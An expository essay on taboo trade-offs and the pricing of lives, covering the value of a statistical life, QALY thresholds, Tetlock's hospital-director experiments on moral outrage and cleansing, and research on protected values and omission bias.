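# Taboo trade-offs and outrage at pricing lives in reasoning about catastrophic risk

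## What it means to put a price on a life

A taboo trade-off is a choice that weighs something a community considers beyond price, such as a human life, against something it routinely buys and sells, such as equipment or labour. Many people take offence at even being asked to consider such a choice, and at whoever asks them. Economists and safety regulators routinely make this comparison because they have to decide how much of a limited budget to spend on preventing deaths. These two attitudes conflict in disputes over car design, industrial hazards and air pollution, and more recently over how much risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would be worth accepting for AI's benefits.

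*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) describes a simple hypothetical case. Robert, who directs care at a major hospital, can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that would save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. The psychologists used this case in an experiment on how onlookers judge such decisions.

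### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Tetlock and colleagues start from the idea of a sacred value, which they define as any value that a moral community treats, openly or tacitly, as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods or exchange it for them. Sacred values need not be religious. The examples they give include racial equality and individual autonomy as well as faith in God.

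A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, such as money against a house, food or a cleaner's work. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good. Robert's choice is taboo because he must weigh a boy's life against a sum of money. Buying votes and paying someone to serve one's prison sentence are also taboo trade-offs. In a tragic trade-off, both sides are sacred. The researchers wrote a second version of the hospital case as an example, in which Robert has one donated liver and two equally sick boys, aged five and six, and money plays no part. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, later used the same three categories to study how difficult people find such choices.

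The boundary between routine and taboo trade-offs varies from person to person, and Tetlock's group expected it to shift with ideology and historical period. A free-market libertarian may see nothing wrong with a contract to sell a kidney, while someone on the left may object that even a doctor's fee puts a price on health. The wording of a choice matters too. Tetlock's group described Robert's million as money, but a person could also describe it in terms of lives, since better equipment presumably helps other patients, some of whom might otherwise die.

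Fiske and Tetlock's earlier definition, in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997), covers any *explicit* comparison or transaction that violates deep intuitions about a relationship and the values that come with it. Their example is a parent who is asked to estimate the monetary worth of her children. The question offends because it requires an open comparison. She may well have traded money against her children's good many times without offending anybody, by turning down a better-paid job to be at home, or by taking one and being at home less.

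### Expected deaths and statistical lives

Robert knows whose life he is deciding about. Most safety decisions are different. An agency that tightens a limit on air pollution changes a small probability of death for a very large number of people, and nobody can say in advance which of them it will save. To reason about such cases analysts use expected value, which they get by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If 10,000 people each run a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, the expected number of deaths is

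10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.

One expected death is an average over many such groups or many such years. In any one group and year, if the 10,000 risks are independent, there is about a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that one person does and a 26% chance of two or more deaths. A single explosion that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening and would kill all 10,000 people also has an expected toll of one death, although in nearly every case it kills no one. Expected value treats the two hazards as equal, so someone who thinks that a catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths will want to add something to the calculation.

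An identified life belongs to a person whom the decision-maker can point to. A statistical life is one expected death that a measure prevents, without anyone knowing whose death it would have been. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the difference with two cases. If the public hears that a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, many people will send small donations. If the public hears that hospitals will get worse without a sales tax, and that slightly more people will die as a result, few will donate. The people who die in the worse hospitals are as real as the girl, but nobody can name them beforehand. In *The Rights of Statistical People*, the legal scholar Heinzerling (2000) objects that cost-benefit balancing denies such people a right against harm.

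### The value of a statistical life

Suppose now that each of the 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove the 1-in-10,000 risk altogether. Together they would pay $10 million, and the money would prevent one expected death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. In general, if *N* people would each pay an amount *w* to reduce their risk of death by *p*, the group pays *Nw* and prevents *Np* expected deaths, so that

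value of a statistical life = *Nw* / *Np* = *w* / *p*.

The size of the group cancels out. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains the idea with other numbers. If 100,000 people pay $100 each for a reduction of 1 in 100,000, the answer is again $10 million.

Economists infer the amounts largely from what people already do. Riskier jobs tend to pay more, and in an interview with Marketplace (2019) the economist Kip Viscusi put the difference at about $1,000 a year for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work. Ten thousand such workers would together receive an extra $10 million, and one of them would be expected to die. These workers are paid to take on a risk rather than paying to remove one, but for small risks economists treat the two sums as estimates of the same quantity. The EPA notes that purchases of smoke detectors and optional car safety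 features also give evidence, and some researchers ask people what they would pay.

Government departments turn this evidence into official figures. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The method stayed the same over those years, and the figure rose because prices and real incomes did. Such a rise makes sense in a measure of how much people would pay for safety, since people with more money pay more, but it would be odd in a measure of what a life is worth. The EPA's default estimate is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts are to update to the year of the analysis and apply to everyone, regardless of age or income.

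Nobody would accept any of these sums in exchange for certain death. Suppose a woman pays $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk. At the same rate she would pay $100,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk and $10 million to escape certain death, but she would probably run out of money well before that. If somebody offered her $10 million to die tomorrow, she would almost certainly refuse, because she could not spend it. The ratio *w* / *p* describes her behaviour near the small risks from which economists measured it, and the derivation does not justify extending it to a probability of one. The EPA gives the same caution and adds that its regulations typically reduce risks by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* quotes the economist Alan Krupnick, who describes the figure as the value of reducing one's risk of death "by a little bit".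 The figure therefore does not apply directly to Johnny, who will die without the transplant.

The name "value of statistical life" has caused much of the trouble. American interest in valuing lives goes back to Cold War studies of bombing strategy for the US Air Force, and the first methods relied mainly on a person's earnings. Schelling introduced the phrase in a 1968 essay. According to Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, he hoped to avoid the moral problem of valuing life by talking about risk, but made it worse. In a 2010 white paper, the EPA proposed calling it the value of mortality risk and stating it in dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. On that scale, $10 million per statistical life becomes $10 per micro-risk. The data and totals would be the same, but the agency hoped that fewer people would think of a mugger demanding their money or their life. The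 DOT's current guidance still uses the old name.

### Counting years of healthy life

Transport and environmental agencies count deaths, but health services often count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY equals one year in perfect health. To calculate the QALYs from a treatment, analysts multiply each year of life it gives by a quality-of-life score, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, gives the example of a patient who would live three years at a score of 0.61 without a new drug and five years at 0.97 with it, a gain of 4.85 − 1.83 = 3.02 QALYs.

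The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends what the National Health Service should fund, compares that gain with the extra cost. According to NICE, its standard threshold rose in 2026 to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. For medicines against ultra-rare diseases, the threshold goes up to £300,000. At £35,000 per QALY, the patient's drug could cost about £105,700 more than existing care and still count as good value.

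### The price in every budget

NICE is unusual in publishing such a number. POST cites a review of 19 high-income countries in which 15 used QALYs to make decisions, but only England, Ireland and the Netherlands had a formal, explicit threshold. The other countries that use QALYs also turn some treatments down, and anyone who went through their decisions could work out roughly what threshold they apply.

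The same holds for any body with a limited budget for safety. Suppose a road authority builds a crash barrier at a cost of $5 million per expected death prevented and declines to build another at $20 million. If cost was its only reason, it has put a price of at least $5 million and less than $20 million on preventing an expected death, even if nobody wrote one down. More decisions would narrow the range. To avoid setting a price, the authority would have to pay any sum for the smallest reduction in risk, which would leave no money for other roads.

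Leaving the price of a life unstated can lead to avoidable deaths, because nobody notices when it differs greatly between decisions. Conversable Economist's *Value of a Statistical Life* (2023) gives the example of one regulation that saves lives at $100,000 each and another that saves them at $100 million each. The money that saves one life under the second would save a thousand under the first, if the first could be extended at the same cost per life. This is the strongest practical argument for stating the price, though it does not prove that all prices should be equal. *Public Policy Toward Life Saving* (1979) shows that spending a health budget to save the most lives may conflict with spending it as the people at risk would wish. They may, for instance, be willing to pay more to avoid a death from cancer than a death in an accident, and the EPA's white paper argued that there was enough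 evidence of this to include it in the agency's analyses.

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports economists' insistence that taboo trade-offs are unavoidable in a world of scarce resources. The argument is hard to fault as far as it goes, yet people recoil when they hear the price. In the hospital experiment, they judged Robert more harshly for thinking long about the million dollars, even when he saved the boy. Both can be true because, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, a sacred value is defined by what a community declares, and its members may choose differently in practice. For example, a town can sincerely call life priceless and still vote against funding a second ambulance.

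Withdrawing a price can also draw condemnation, so a dislike of dollar values cannot fully explain the outrage at pricing lives. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, saying that its estimates had conveyed too much certainty. *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* declared that the agency now valued human life at zero dollars.

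Officials who must make these decisions have reason to keep quiet about them. In 1997, Fiske and Tetlock hypothesized that officials would obscure the trade-off, pass it to someone else or put it off, and that reasoning openly about it would probably be the least effective way to escape blame. They had some pilot data to support their account of how observers react.

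## Why weighing a life against money provokes outrage

Officials who hide the price they put on safety presumably expect the public to punish them for naming it. Fiske and Tetlock tried to explain why the public would want to punish them. Being asked to put a price on a life can offend people before anyone mentions a sum, so their outrage can't be only about the figure being too low. The explanation starts from a theory of how people in any society deal with one another, developed by Alan Fiske, who worked in both anthropology and psychology.

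### Four kinds of relationship

According to Fiske's theory, people build their relationships out of four basic models. In communal sharing, the members of a group treat what they have as belonging to all of them and keep no accounts, as many families do. A mother nurses her sick child without recording the hours, and it would be cruel of her to demand a promise of payment first. In authority ranking, people stand above or below one another and owe obedience or respect accordingly. A recruit owes his sergeant a salute and can't bargain over it. In equality matching, people take turns or return like for like, as the members of a car pool do. Market pricing covers wages, rents and anything else people settle at a rate, such as dollars per hour.

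Fiske and Tetlock compare the four models to scales of measurement. Communal sharing only separates members from outsiders. Authority ranking puts people in order without fixing how far apart they are. Equality matching allows addition and subtraction, so someone who has driven the car pool three times when the others have driven five times owes two turns. Only market pricing gives meaning to ratios, which people need to trade unlike things in any proportion. The value of a statistical life is one such ratio. If a newcomer to the car pool owns a Mercedes and proposes to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth because her car is more comfortable, she is valuing a ride with her at 8/5 of a ride with anybody else. The others can follow the arithmetic, and each of them made a similar comparison when choosing a car to buy, but they will probably think her proposal selfish and rather odd.

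On this account, a trade-off becomes taboo when someone applies market pricing to something that a different model governs. Fiske and Tetlock think that most Americans regard the human body and people's most basic needs as matters for communal sharing. Under communal sharing, a dying boy's claim on the hospital does not depend on what a liver costs. People accept that the hospital buys equipment and hires doctors at market rates, but Robert, the hospital director, offends them when he weighs the boy's claim against those purchases.

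Cultures differ in what they place under each of the four models. Among the Moose (pronounced MOH-say) of rural Burkina Faso, neighbours help build a house for nothing and would be insulted by an offer of wages, although they work for wages elsewhere. French colonists paid for so many things that the Moose came to tell a story in which French parents keep accounts on their children and give each one an itemized bill when they grow up. The boundaries between the models also move within a culture. During the American Civil War, a conscript with enough money could pay another man to serve in his place, but by the First World War Americans no longer accepted this. The boundaries can even move within a conversation. Tetlock reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody has redescribed it as routine or tragic.

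Fiske and Tetlock also predicted how strong the reaction would be. They ordered the models as communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing, and proposed that people object more when a trade-off crosses more steps, and more when it moves towards the market than away from it. Buying a kidney goes from communal sharing to market pricing, so it should offend more than bribing an official, which starts one step nearer, at authority ranking. Direction matters for small things too, since one may buy a friend a birthday present but the friend should not sell it. Fiske and Tetlock offered the ordering as a general tendency and named cultures in which it may differ.

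The theory's weakness is that somebody has to decide beforehand which model governs a thing. If the only evidence that a boundary exists is that people get angry when someone crosses it, the theory cannot be proved wrong. Military service, for example, has been classified in two ways. In 1997 Fiske and Tetlock described the Civil War draft as an equal obligation on all able-bodied men, which makes it equality matching, one step from the market. Three years later, Tetlock and colleagues placed the duty to serve under authority ranking, two steps from the market. Both descriptions are reasonable, so it is hard to derive a firm prediction from either.

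### To compare is to betray

Tetlock's group explain people's refusal to compare a life with money through constitutive incommensurability, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz and the sociologist Émile Durkheim. Two values are constitutively incommensurable when people believe that comparing them damages one of them. As the researchers put it, "To compare is to destroy". Raz's example is comparing a marriage with a pay rise. A husband who works out what pay rise would make up for losing his wife has stopped treating her as a wife should be treated, even if the figure is very high and he stays. The group accept that comparing a life with money is also hard, but they argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain the refusal, because shoppers compare apples with oranges without shame.

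This is a claim about what people believe, and it could be correct even if every value can in fact be compared with every other. If the comparison itself is the offence, spending longer on it should make the offence worse, and choosing rightly in the end should not entirely make up for it. The difficulty of the choice alone would not lead to this prediction. In a tragic trade-off, neither side degrades the other, so long thought should look like respect. Tetlock's group designed the hospital experiment around this contrast.

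### Outrage and cleansing

According to Tetlock's sacred-value-protection model, people who believe that someone has crossed one of these boundaries respond with moral outrage, which has three parts: they think badly of the person's character, feel anger or contempt, and want to punish or shun the person. They may also turn on anyone who fails to join in, such as the hospital's board if it heard how Robert had reasoned and did nothing.

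The other response, moral cleansing, concerns people's own standing. According to the model, people who merely contemplate a taboo trade-off feel tainted and look for a way to reaffirm the value, even if the trade-off never tempted them. Tetlock's group draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's idea that people briefly accept a proposition while understanding it, so a reader who rejects the sale of babies with disgust has still accepted it for an instant. Older theories of cognitive dissonance mostly dealt with people who had acted against their own principles, whereas this model predicts that reading a questionnaire is enough to make people feel tainted.

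In the model, people respond in both ways to convince themselves that they are decent and to uphold the norm in front of others. They should therefore show more outrage when people who share their beliefs are watching, but the researchers left that prediction for later work.

### Buying votes, babies and a way out of jail

For their first experiment, between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock's group recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political organizations ranging from the Libertarian Party to the Socialist Workers Party. The researchers asked the students to imagine that they could permit or forbid various deals. Five were routine: buying food, buying a house, and paying a cleaner, a doctor or a defence lawyer. The other nine involved things the researchers chose because Americans could not legally buy or sell them: body parts for transplant, surrogate motherhood, adoption rights for orphans,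 votes, citizenship, the right to a jury trial, sex, a substitute to serve one's jail sentence and a substitute to answer one's draft call.

The students rated each deal on several seven-point scales. They rated whether the law should allow it, how much it upset or angered them, and how cruel, irrational or crazy they would consider someone willing to permit it. The researchers calculated an outrage score from these answers, which averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones. The difference is large, although 4.48 is only about half a point above the middle of the scale. The parts of outrage also tended to occur together. Students who thought worse of a supporter's character felt more anger. They also disapproved more of a student politician who had declined to oppose funding for a group that invited an advocate of selling adoption rights, though this relationship was weaker.

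Libertarians showed almost no outrage at any of the transactions, while liberals, conservatives and socialists all did. Socialists also took more offence than the others at the routine purchases, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying doctors and lawyers. This is roughly what we would expect if people differ in how much of life they place under market pricing. In their written comments, libertarians directed most of their anger at "moral busy bodies", whom they accused of inventing harms to third parties to justify regulation.

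These comparisons rest on only 90 of the 127 students, because the others fitted none of the four ideological groups, which were small (34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 socialists and 12 libertarians). The sorting also helped to produce the result, because a student had to reject state interference in any form of consensual sex to count as a libertarian, and prostitution was one of the nine deals. Some students may simply have been reacting to the law, since the taboo deals were illegal and the routine ones were not. The experiment also does not test whether outrage grows with the number of steps between models, because the researchers report a single average for votes, kidneys and everything else.

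To measure cleansing, they asked the students how willing they would be to help fight a fictitious ballot proposal to legalize the buying and selling of adoption rights. Half the students answered before they saw the list of taboo deals and half afterwards. Liberals who answered before averaged 4.35, and those who answered after averaged 5.68. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference to libertarians, who averaged near 2.1 either way, or to socialists, who were already at about 5.4. Order had no effect across all the students together, so the evidence for cleansing comes from the liberals and conservatives, among whom order explained about 8% of the variation in willingness.

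### The hospital director

In the second experiment, 228 participants each read one of eight versions of Robert's decision, with about 28 people per version. The versions covered every combination of three factors. Robert faced either the taboo choice or the tragic one, he either saved Johnny or did not, and he either found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and made it only after much time and thought. Participants then rated the decision and said what they would do about Robert.

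| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Taboo: the boy or the money | Tragic: one boy or the other |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage when Robert saved Johnny | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| Outrage when he did not | 5.41 | 3.81 |
| Outrage at a quick, easy decision | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| Outrage at a slow, difficult decision | 4.48 | 3.18 |
| Willingness to volunteer after a quick decision | 4.46 | 4.27 |
| Willingness to volunteer after a slow decision | 5.33 | 3.87 |

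Readers cared a great deal about what Robert chose when money was at stake, but they hardly minded which of the boys he saved when he had to choose between them. As the theory predicted, a slow, difficult decision raised outrage from 3.23 to 4.48 in the taboo case and lowered it from 4.37 to 3.18 in the tragic case.

Readers judged Robert least harshly, at 1.51, when he quickly chose saving Johnny over keeping the money, and most harshly, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then kept the money. If the groups were about equal in size, he scored roughly 3.4 when he thought for a long time and then saved the boy. On that estimate, hesitating raised his score by nearly two points when he saved the boy, as most readers wanted, but by only about 0.6 when he kept the money. Even so, 3.4 is below the middle of the scale, and readers judged him more harshly when he chose quickly between two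 boys.

Readers were also less eager to punish Robert than one might expect from their outrage scores. The punishment score combined three questions: whether he should lose his job, whether he should go unpunished, and whether the reader would end a friendship with him over the decision. It averaged 3.01 in the taboo case and 2.67 in the tragic case, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The slow Robert who kept the money again received the highest score of the eight versions. The quick Robert who saved Johnny received the lowest, but the scores for the two Roberts who had deliberated at length between the boys were about as low.

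The researchers defined outrage more narrowly in this experiment than in the first one. They combined ratings of the decision as bad, foolish, negative, immoral and unfair with a rating of disgust, and did not ask about anger. Punishment was a separate scale that correlated with outrage at 0.63, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. A score of 5.41 therefore indicates strong disapproval of what Robert did, but participants may or may not have been angry at him. Tetlock's group leave open when outrage is a single reaction and when it is several distinct ones.

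To measure moral cleansing, the researchers asked readers whether they would give some of their time to a city campaign to increase organ donations. Willingness averaged 4.88 after a taboo version and 4.06 after a tragic one. It was highest when Robert had deliberated for a long time about the money, and it stayed high even if he then saved the boy. The researchers suggested afterwards that these readers could not easily condemn a man who had done the right thing, but felt it had been a close call and the next child might be less lucky.

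### Other readings of the hospital results

Some of the outrage at Robert may have had little to do with sacred values. A reader who approves of pricing lives could also think that he should have paid for the transplant. $1,000,000 looks low compared with the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per statistical life, although the department's figure applies only to small risks. The story also does not say that anybody would die without the new equipment. Robert may have scored 5.41 for keeping the money partly because readers thought he had made a bad trade.

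The effect of deliberation is better evidence for a taboo, because people who see nothing wrong with comparing lives and money have no obvious reason to mind Robert's taking his time. They might still draw conclusions from it, though, since people usually take longest over options that seem nearly equal to them. If Robert agonizes over the million dollars, he appears to value Johnny's life at about that much, and a reader who values it far more will think less of him. If he agonizes over two equally sick boys, he has understood that their claims are equal, whereas a snap decision suggests carelessness or favouritism. Readers could therefore respond as they did without believing that the comparison itself corrupts. The researchers paraphrase them as saying that anybody who thinks so long about the dollar value of a child's life is morally suspect, which fits either explanation.

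A further experiment could separate the two explanations by having Robert hesitate for a long time over a lopsided choice with lives on both sides, such as one boy against five, which none of the eight versions included. If readers condemned him for that too, they would be judging him by what his hesitation reveals, and explaining their reaction would not require a special taboo on money. If they respected him for it, constitutive incommensurability would look much stronger.

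The wording also ties time to difficulty. Robert decides either quickly and easily or slowly and with difficulty, so the results do not show whether readers held his speed or his ease of mind against him, or, in the slow version, his delay or his doubt. It is therefore unclear how well the finding applies to real institutions. A safety agency may spend two years on a decision because the law requires a consultation, even if nobody there finds the choice hard, and the public may not react to it as readers did to Robert.

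Cleansing is harder still to interpret, and Tetlock's group offers two explanations. People may feel dirty after thinking about a taboo trade-off and want to feel clean again. Or they may have learned of a practical problem from the questionnaire and offered to help with it. The practical explanation fits the first experiment well. Students who had just read about buying adoption rights had reason to think that some people wanted this, and so to take the ballot proposal more seriously.

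This explanation fits the hospital study less well. Both versions of the story mention a shortage of organ donors. In the tragic version, the shortage means that one boy goes without a liver whatever Robert does, yet its readers were less willing to help with the donation campaign than readers of the taboo version. One could reply that a director who nearly chose the money seems dangerous to future patients, and that more donors would leave fewer children dependent on his decisions. The study also had no neutral version, so the taboo story may have raised readers' willingness to help, or the tragic one may have lowered it. A later study of moral judgement by Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) did include control scenarios beside taboo and tragic ones, and each of its 315 participants read 24 scenarios.

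Another experiment in the same paper by Tetlock's group supports the explanation that people want to feel morally clean. The researchers asked 330 people to play insurance agents and set a premium for a house in an area with a high risk of fire. Some of them then learned that most people in the high-risk areas were Black. Liberals who learned this became keener on attending events such as a rally for racial equality, and somewhat keener on helping to find a missing student. The student's disappearance had nothing to do with insurance or race, so a practical response to discrimination would not explain their interest in helping. These participants had set a price themselves, however, while those in the hospital experiment had only read about Robert, and the effect was correspondingly bigger, explaining 21% of the variation in cleansing compared with 7%.

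In all these experiments, participants expressed cleansing only by circling a number on a form. Nobody gave up an afternoon for organ donation, and the ballot proposal they could oppose did not exist. The researchers expected at one point that expressing outrage would reduce the need for cleansing, or that cleansing would reduce outrage, but they found no sign of either. They suggest that people may do both when neither requires any sacrifice. How much of either people would do if it required real sacrifice is an open question. People who had a child on Robert's waiting list, or who worked on his wards, might also have judged him quite differently from participants who only read a paragraph about him.

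### Evidence from other researchers

*What's bad is easy* (Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, 2007) found a similar dislike of pricing lives in a wider set of cases. The researchers recruited 248 people through the University of Oregon's student newspaper and gave each of them 11 of 22 short scenarios. Eighteen described plans that the researchers thought people might find taboo, and four were tamer counterparts. They combined six measures, including whether any payment could make the plan acceptable, into a disapproval score from 0 to 24.

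The highest score, 18.51, went to a car company that decided against a recall because repairs would cost too much for the number of lives they would save. An electricity company that wanted to save its customers money by accepting more deaths from childhood asthma scored 18.21. A transport department that refused to improve a dangerous highway because of the expense scored 14.52. When it refused because there had been no serious accidents on the road, the score was 4.30. The ten-point gap is in line with a taboo on pricing lives, but the second road was also safer, and people can object to leaving a dangerous road as it is without objecting to the calculation.

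Other scenarios fit the theory less well. A plan to let soldiers pay to avoid service abroad scored 17.94, about the same as the asthma deaths. Fiske and Tetlock put military service closer to the market than life, so this plan should have offended people less, though some may have been thinking of the soldiers who would have to go instead. The researchers had also thought a plan to clone human cells for burn patients might be taboo, but it scored 5.66, which amounts to approval.

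Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people directly about anger, which the hospital experiment had not done. People rated their agreement that a plan made them angry on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.95 for the car company that weighed repair costs against lives and 1.49 for the highway without serious accidents. Ratings of disgust showed the same pattern. A warning in the instructions that some of the plans could seem "somewhat yucky" may have contributed a little to these reactions.

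People also found the worst scenarios easy to judge. Among the 13 scenarios with above-average disapproval, the more people disapproved, the less difficulty they reported, with a correlation of −0.80. They had the most trouble with plans they found middling. This counts against the idea that people reject taboo trade-offs because the comparison is too hard for them. It may also help explain why people thought less of Robert for struggling with the decision, since readers who saw at once that he should save the boy would think something was wrong with a man who couldn't see it.

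The reaction was sometimes mild. In a second experiment, with 719 students in Texas, the same researchers described a transport department that would not widen a dangerous road because each life saved would cost $20 million. They asked whether the students would accept a tax rebate in return. The answers averaged 4.68 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (definitely). On average, then, students who had just heard that they would profit were only mildly opposed to putting an explicit price on human life.

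Neither of these other groups repeated the hospital experiment. Lichtenstein and colleagues did not vary how long anyone deliberated, and Kim and colleagues gave each participant many scenarios and collected judgements in two passes. Studies by different researchers, using different cases, support the general claim that people disapprove strongly of trading lives for money. Tetlock's data also showed clearly that people blame someone for thinking it over, but that finding rests on only 228 people and a single story. It should be repeated with other stories, and with time and difficulty varied separately.

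### How fear of blame affects decisions

There is some experimental evidence that people change their decisions when they expect this kind of judgement. Fiske and Tetlock describe a simulation by Tetlock and Boettger in which participants played drug regulators deciding on an anti-clotting drug. Its side effects would kill nobody, 100 people or 300 people, and it would save 300, 600 or 900. Some participants would remain anonymous, and others would have to answer for their decision in public. Those who expected to answer for it were much more inclined to postpone the decision when the drug would kill some people and save more. They wanted to wait a year, the longest delay allowed, although the researchers had told them there was almost no chance of a safer drug appearing in that time. Many of them also referred the matter to an invented Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis when they could.

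The regulators were weighing lives against other lives rather than money, so they faced a tragic trade-off, and people evidently try to escape blame for those too. Delay may even have been shrewd. Readers thought better of Robert when he took a long time to choose between two boys, and a regulator who asks for another year looks conscientious in much the same way. Few people would notice the patients the drug would have saved in the meantime, because theirs are statistical lives.

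Politicians have another reason to keep quiet about these trade-offs, because their opponents can gain from exposing them. Fiske and Tetlock expected opposition parties to portray a government's trade-offs as callous, most eagerly when they were unlikely to govern soon. Parties that alternate in power each face the same choices, so they may prefer to agree to leave them to agencies and courts that few voters watch.

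## How absolute protected values are, and what makes a taboo trade-off acceptable

Politicians would have less reason to hide these trade-offs if voters' objections were less absolute than they sound. Taken literally, the view that no sum of money could justify risking a life rules out crossing a road to collect a cheque. Almost everyone takes such risks, but people can sincerely believe in a rule they break every day. So psychologists have questioned people about the rule itself by asking for exceptions, making the harm smaller, rewording the choice or offering something in return.

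### Measuring a protected value

A protected value is one that a person refuses to trade for other values, particularly economic ones. Tetlock's sacred values are similar but belong to a community, whereas researchers identify protected values by asking individuals. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that these values come from rules about what people may do rather than from judgements of how bad the consequences would be.

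Suppose a woman believes that nobody may clear an ancient forest, and she objects to the act of clearing itself. Baron and Spranca predicted that the size of the forest would matter little to her and that she would care most about her own part in clearing it. She would also think it worse to clear a forest than to stand by while a fire destroys one. They expected her to deny that anyone ever needs to make the trade-off, and to feel angry at those who make it.

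Lim and Baron (1997), in *Protected Values in Malaysia, Singapore, and the United States*, tested most of these predictions on 230 students. For each of 20 actions, the students could say that they did not oppose it, that nobody should allow it unless the benefits were great enough, or that nobody should allow it under any circumstances. The last answer, which Lim and Baron counted as a protected value, made up 54.5% of responses, though they had chosen actions likely to provoke it. About 80% of the students in each country gave that answer for exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. Answers varied more between countries on letting people sell their organs for whatever price they could get, which 30% of the Malaysians, 41% of the Americans and 58% of the Singaporeans ruled out absolutely.

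The students also agreed or disagreed with a set of statements about each action.

| Statement | Agreed, among those opposed unless the benefits were great enough | Agreed, among those opposed absolutely |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to own any investment in a company or government that does this | 51% | 84% |
| People who say that anyone needs to do this are only looking out for themselves | 60% | 85% |
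| This would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it | 62% | 87% |
| It is worse if twice as many people do this | 50% | 36% |

Students with a protected value were also angrier, averaging 4.29 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.25 for those who opposed an action less strictly. They did not seem to be merely posturing, since they were only slightly more willing than the others to excuse exaggeration in public debate, and for nine of the 20 actions they were less willing.

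The evidence that people with protected values ignore quantity is weaker. Lichtenstein and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who thinks one abortion is as bad as 100. But in Lim and Baron's study, over a third of the absolute opponents thought it worse if twice as many people took part. When the researchers averaged the answers student by student, the gap between ordinary and absolute opponents almost vanished among the Americans (42% and 39% agreed). Some students may also have meant only that each act is equally wrong, which is consistent with thinking that two are worse than one. People certainly count victims in other settings, for example when they judge serial killers more severely than murderers who killed once (Rottman and Young, 2019).

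### Causing harm and allowing it

People often object more to harm that they cause than to equal or greater harm that they fail to prevent. Psychologists call this omission bias. To measure it in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) described an epidemic that would kill 1,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent those deaths but kill 100 children itself. They asked for the largest number of vaccine deaths at which participants would still start a vaccination programme. Someone who only wanted to minimise deaths would answer 999.

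*Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) found that people with protected values would cause less harm to prevent a larger harm than other people would. Baron and Leshner later found the same in an online experiment with 63 people, using eight problems of this kind. The more protected values people had, the less harm they would cause, with a correlation of −0.35. This relationship is modest, but it is in the direction one would expect if people were following a rule against doing harm.

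Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found the opposite with environmental scenarios. People with protected values tended to prefer acting, and more often thought they were obliged to act than forbidden to. Both results make sense if people who treat the same thing as beyond price can draw different rules from that belief. One person who considers a child's life priceless may refuse to give a vaccine that kills anyone, while another may think it unforgivable to let the epidemic spread. We can't predict which rule someone will follow just from their refusal to put a price on the child's life.

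### Small chances and small amounts of harm

If a loss is infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too:

*p* × ∞ = ∞, for any probability *p* greater than zero.

Someone who places infinite value on a life, and so would accept no benefit in exchange for a certain death, should also refuse any benefit in exchange for a 1-in-10,000,000 chance of one. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. Infinite values also make surveys useless, because if one respondent gives a forest infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everybody else says. Baron and Leshner wanted to know whether people really held their values as absolute or had just not thought of exceptions.

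They began by interviewing 50 students about 13 situations. The students called 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits, and 80% of the students said this about exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals. The interviewer then asked the students to imagine a benefit that would make each of these acceptable. The students could do so for 53% of their protected values, but they withdrew only 10% of their absolute answers. So most of the time, students who had just thought of an exception still said there were none. Perhaps they considered their own examples too far-fetched to count.

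The same request had a larger effect in the online experiment. Among participants who had to find counterexamples for half the problems, absolute answers on those problems fell from 48% to 34%. On the other half, they barely changed, from 46% to 47%. People evidently did not look for exceptions unless asked, and finding one did not make them doubt their other principles.

In a further experiment, which varied the probability of harm, Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine they were US regulators deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. Depending on the case, the wheat might kill one in every million people who ate it, give them a stomach ache, or wipe out one or more wild species. The possible benefits ranged from higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The table shows how often participants approved the wheat when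 the benefit was certain. Participants counted as having a protected value if they had said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or was unacceptable even then.

| Chance of the harm | Approved, no protected value | Approved, protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

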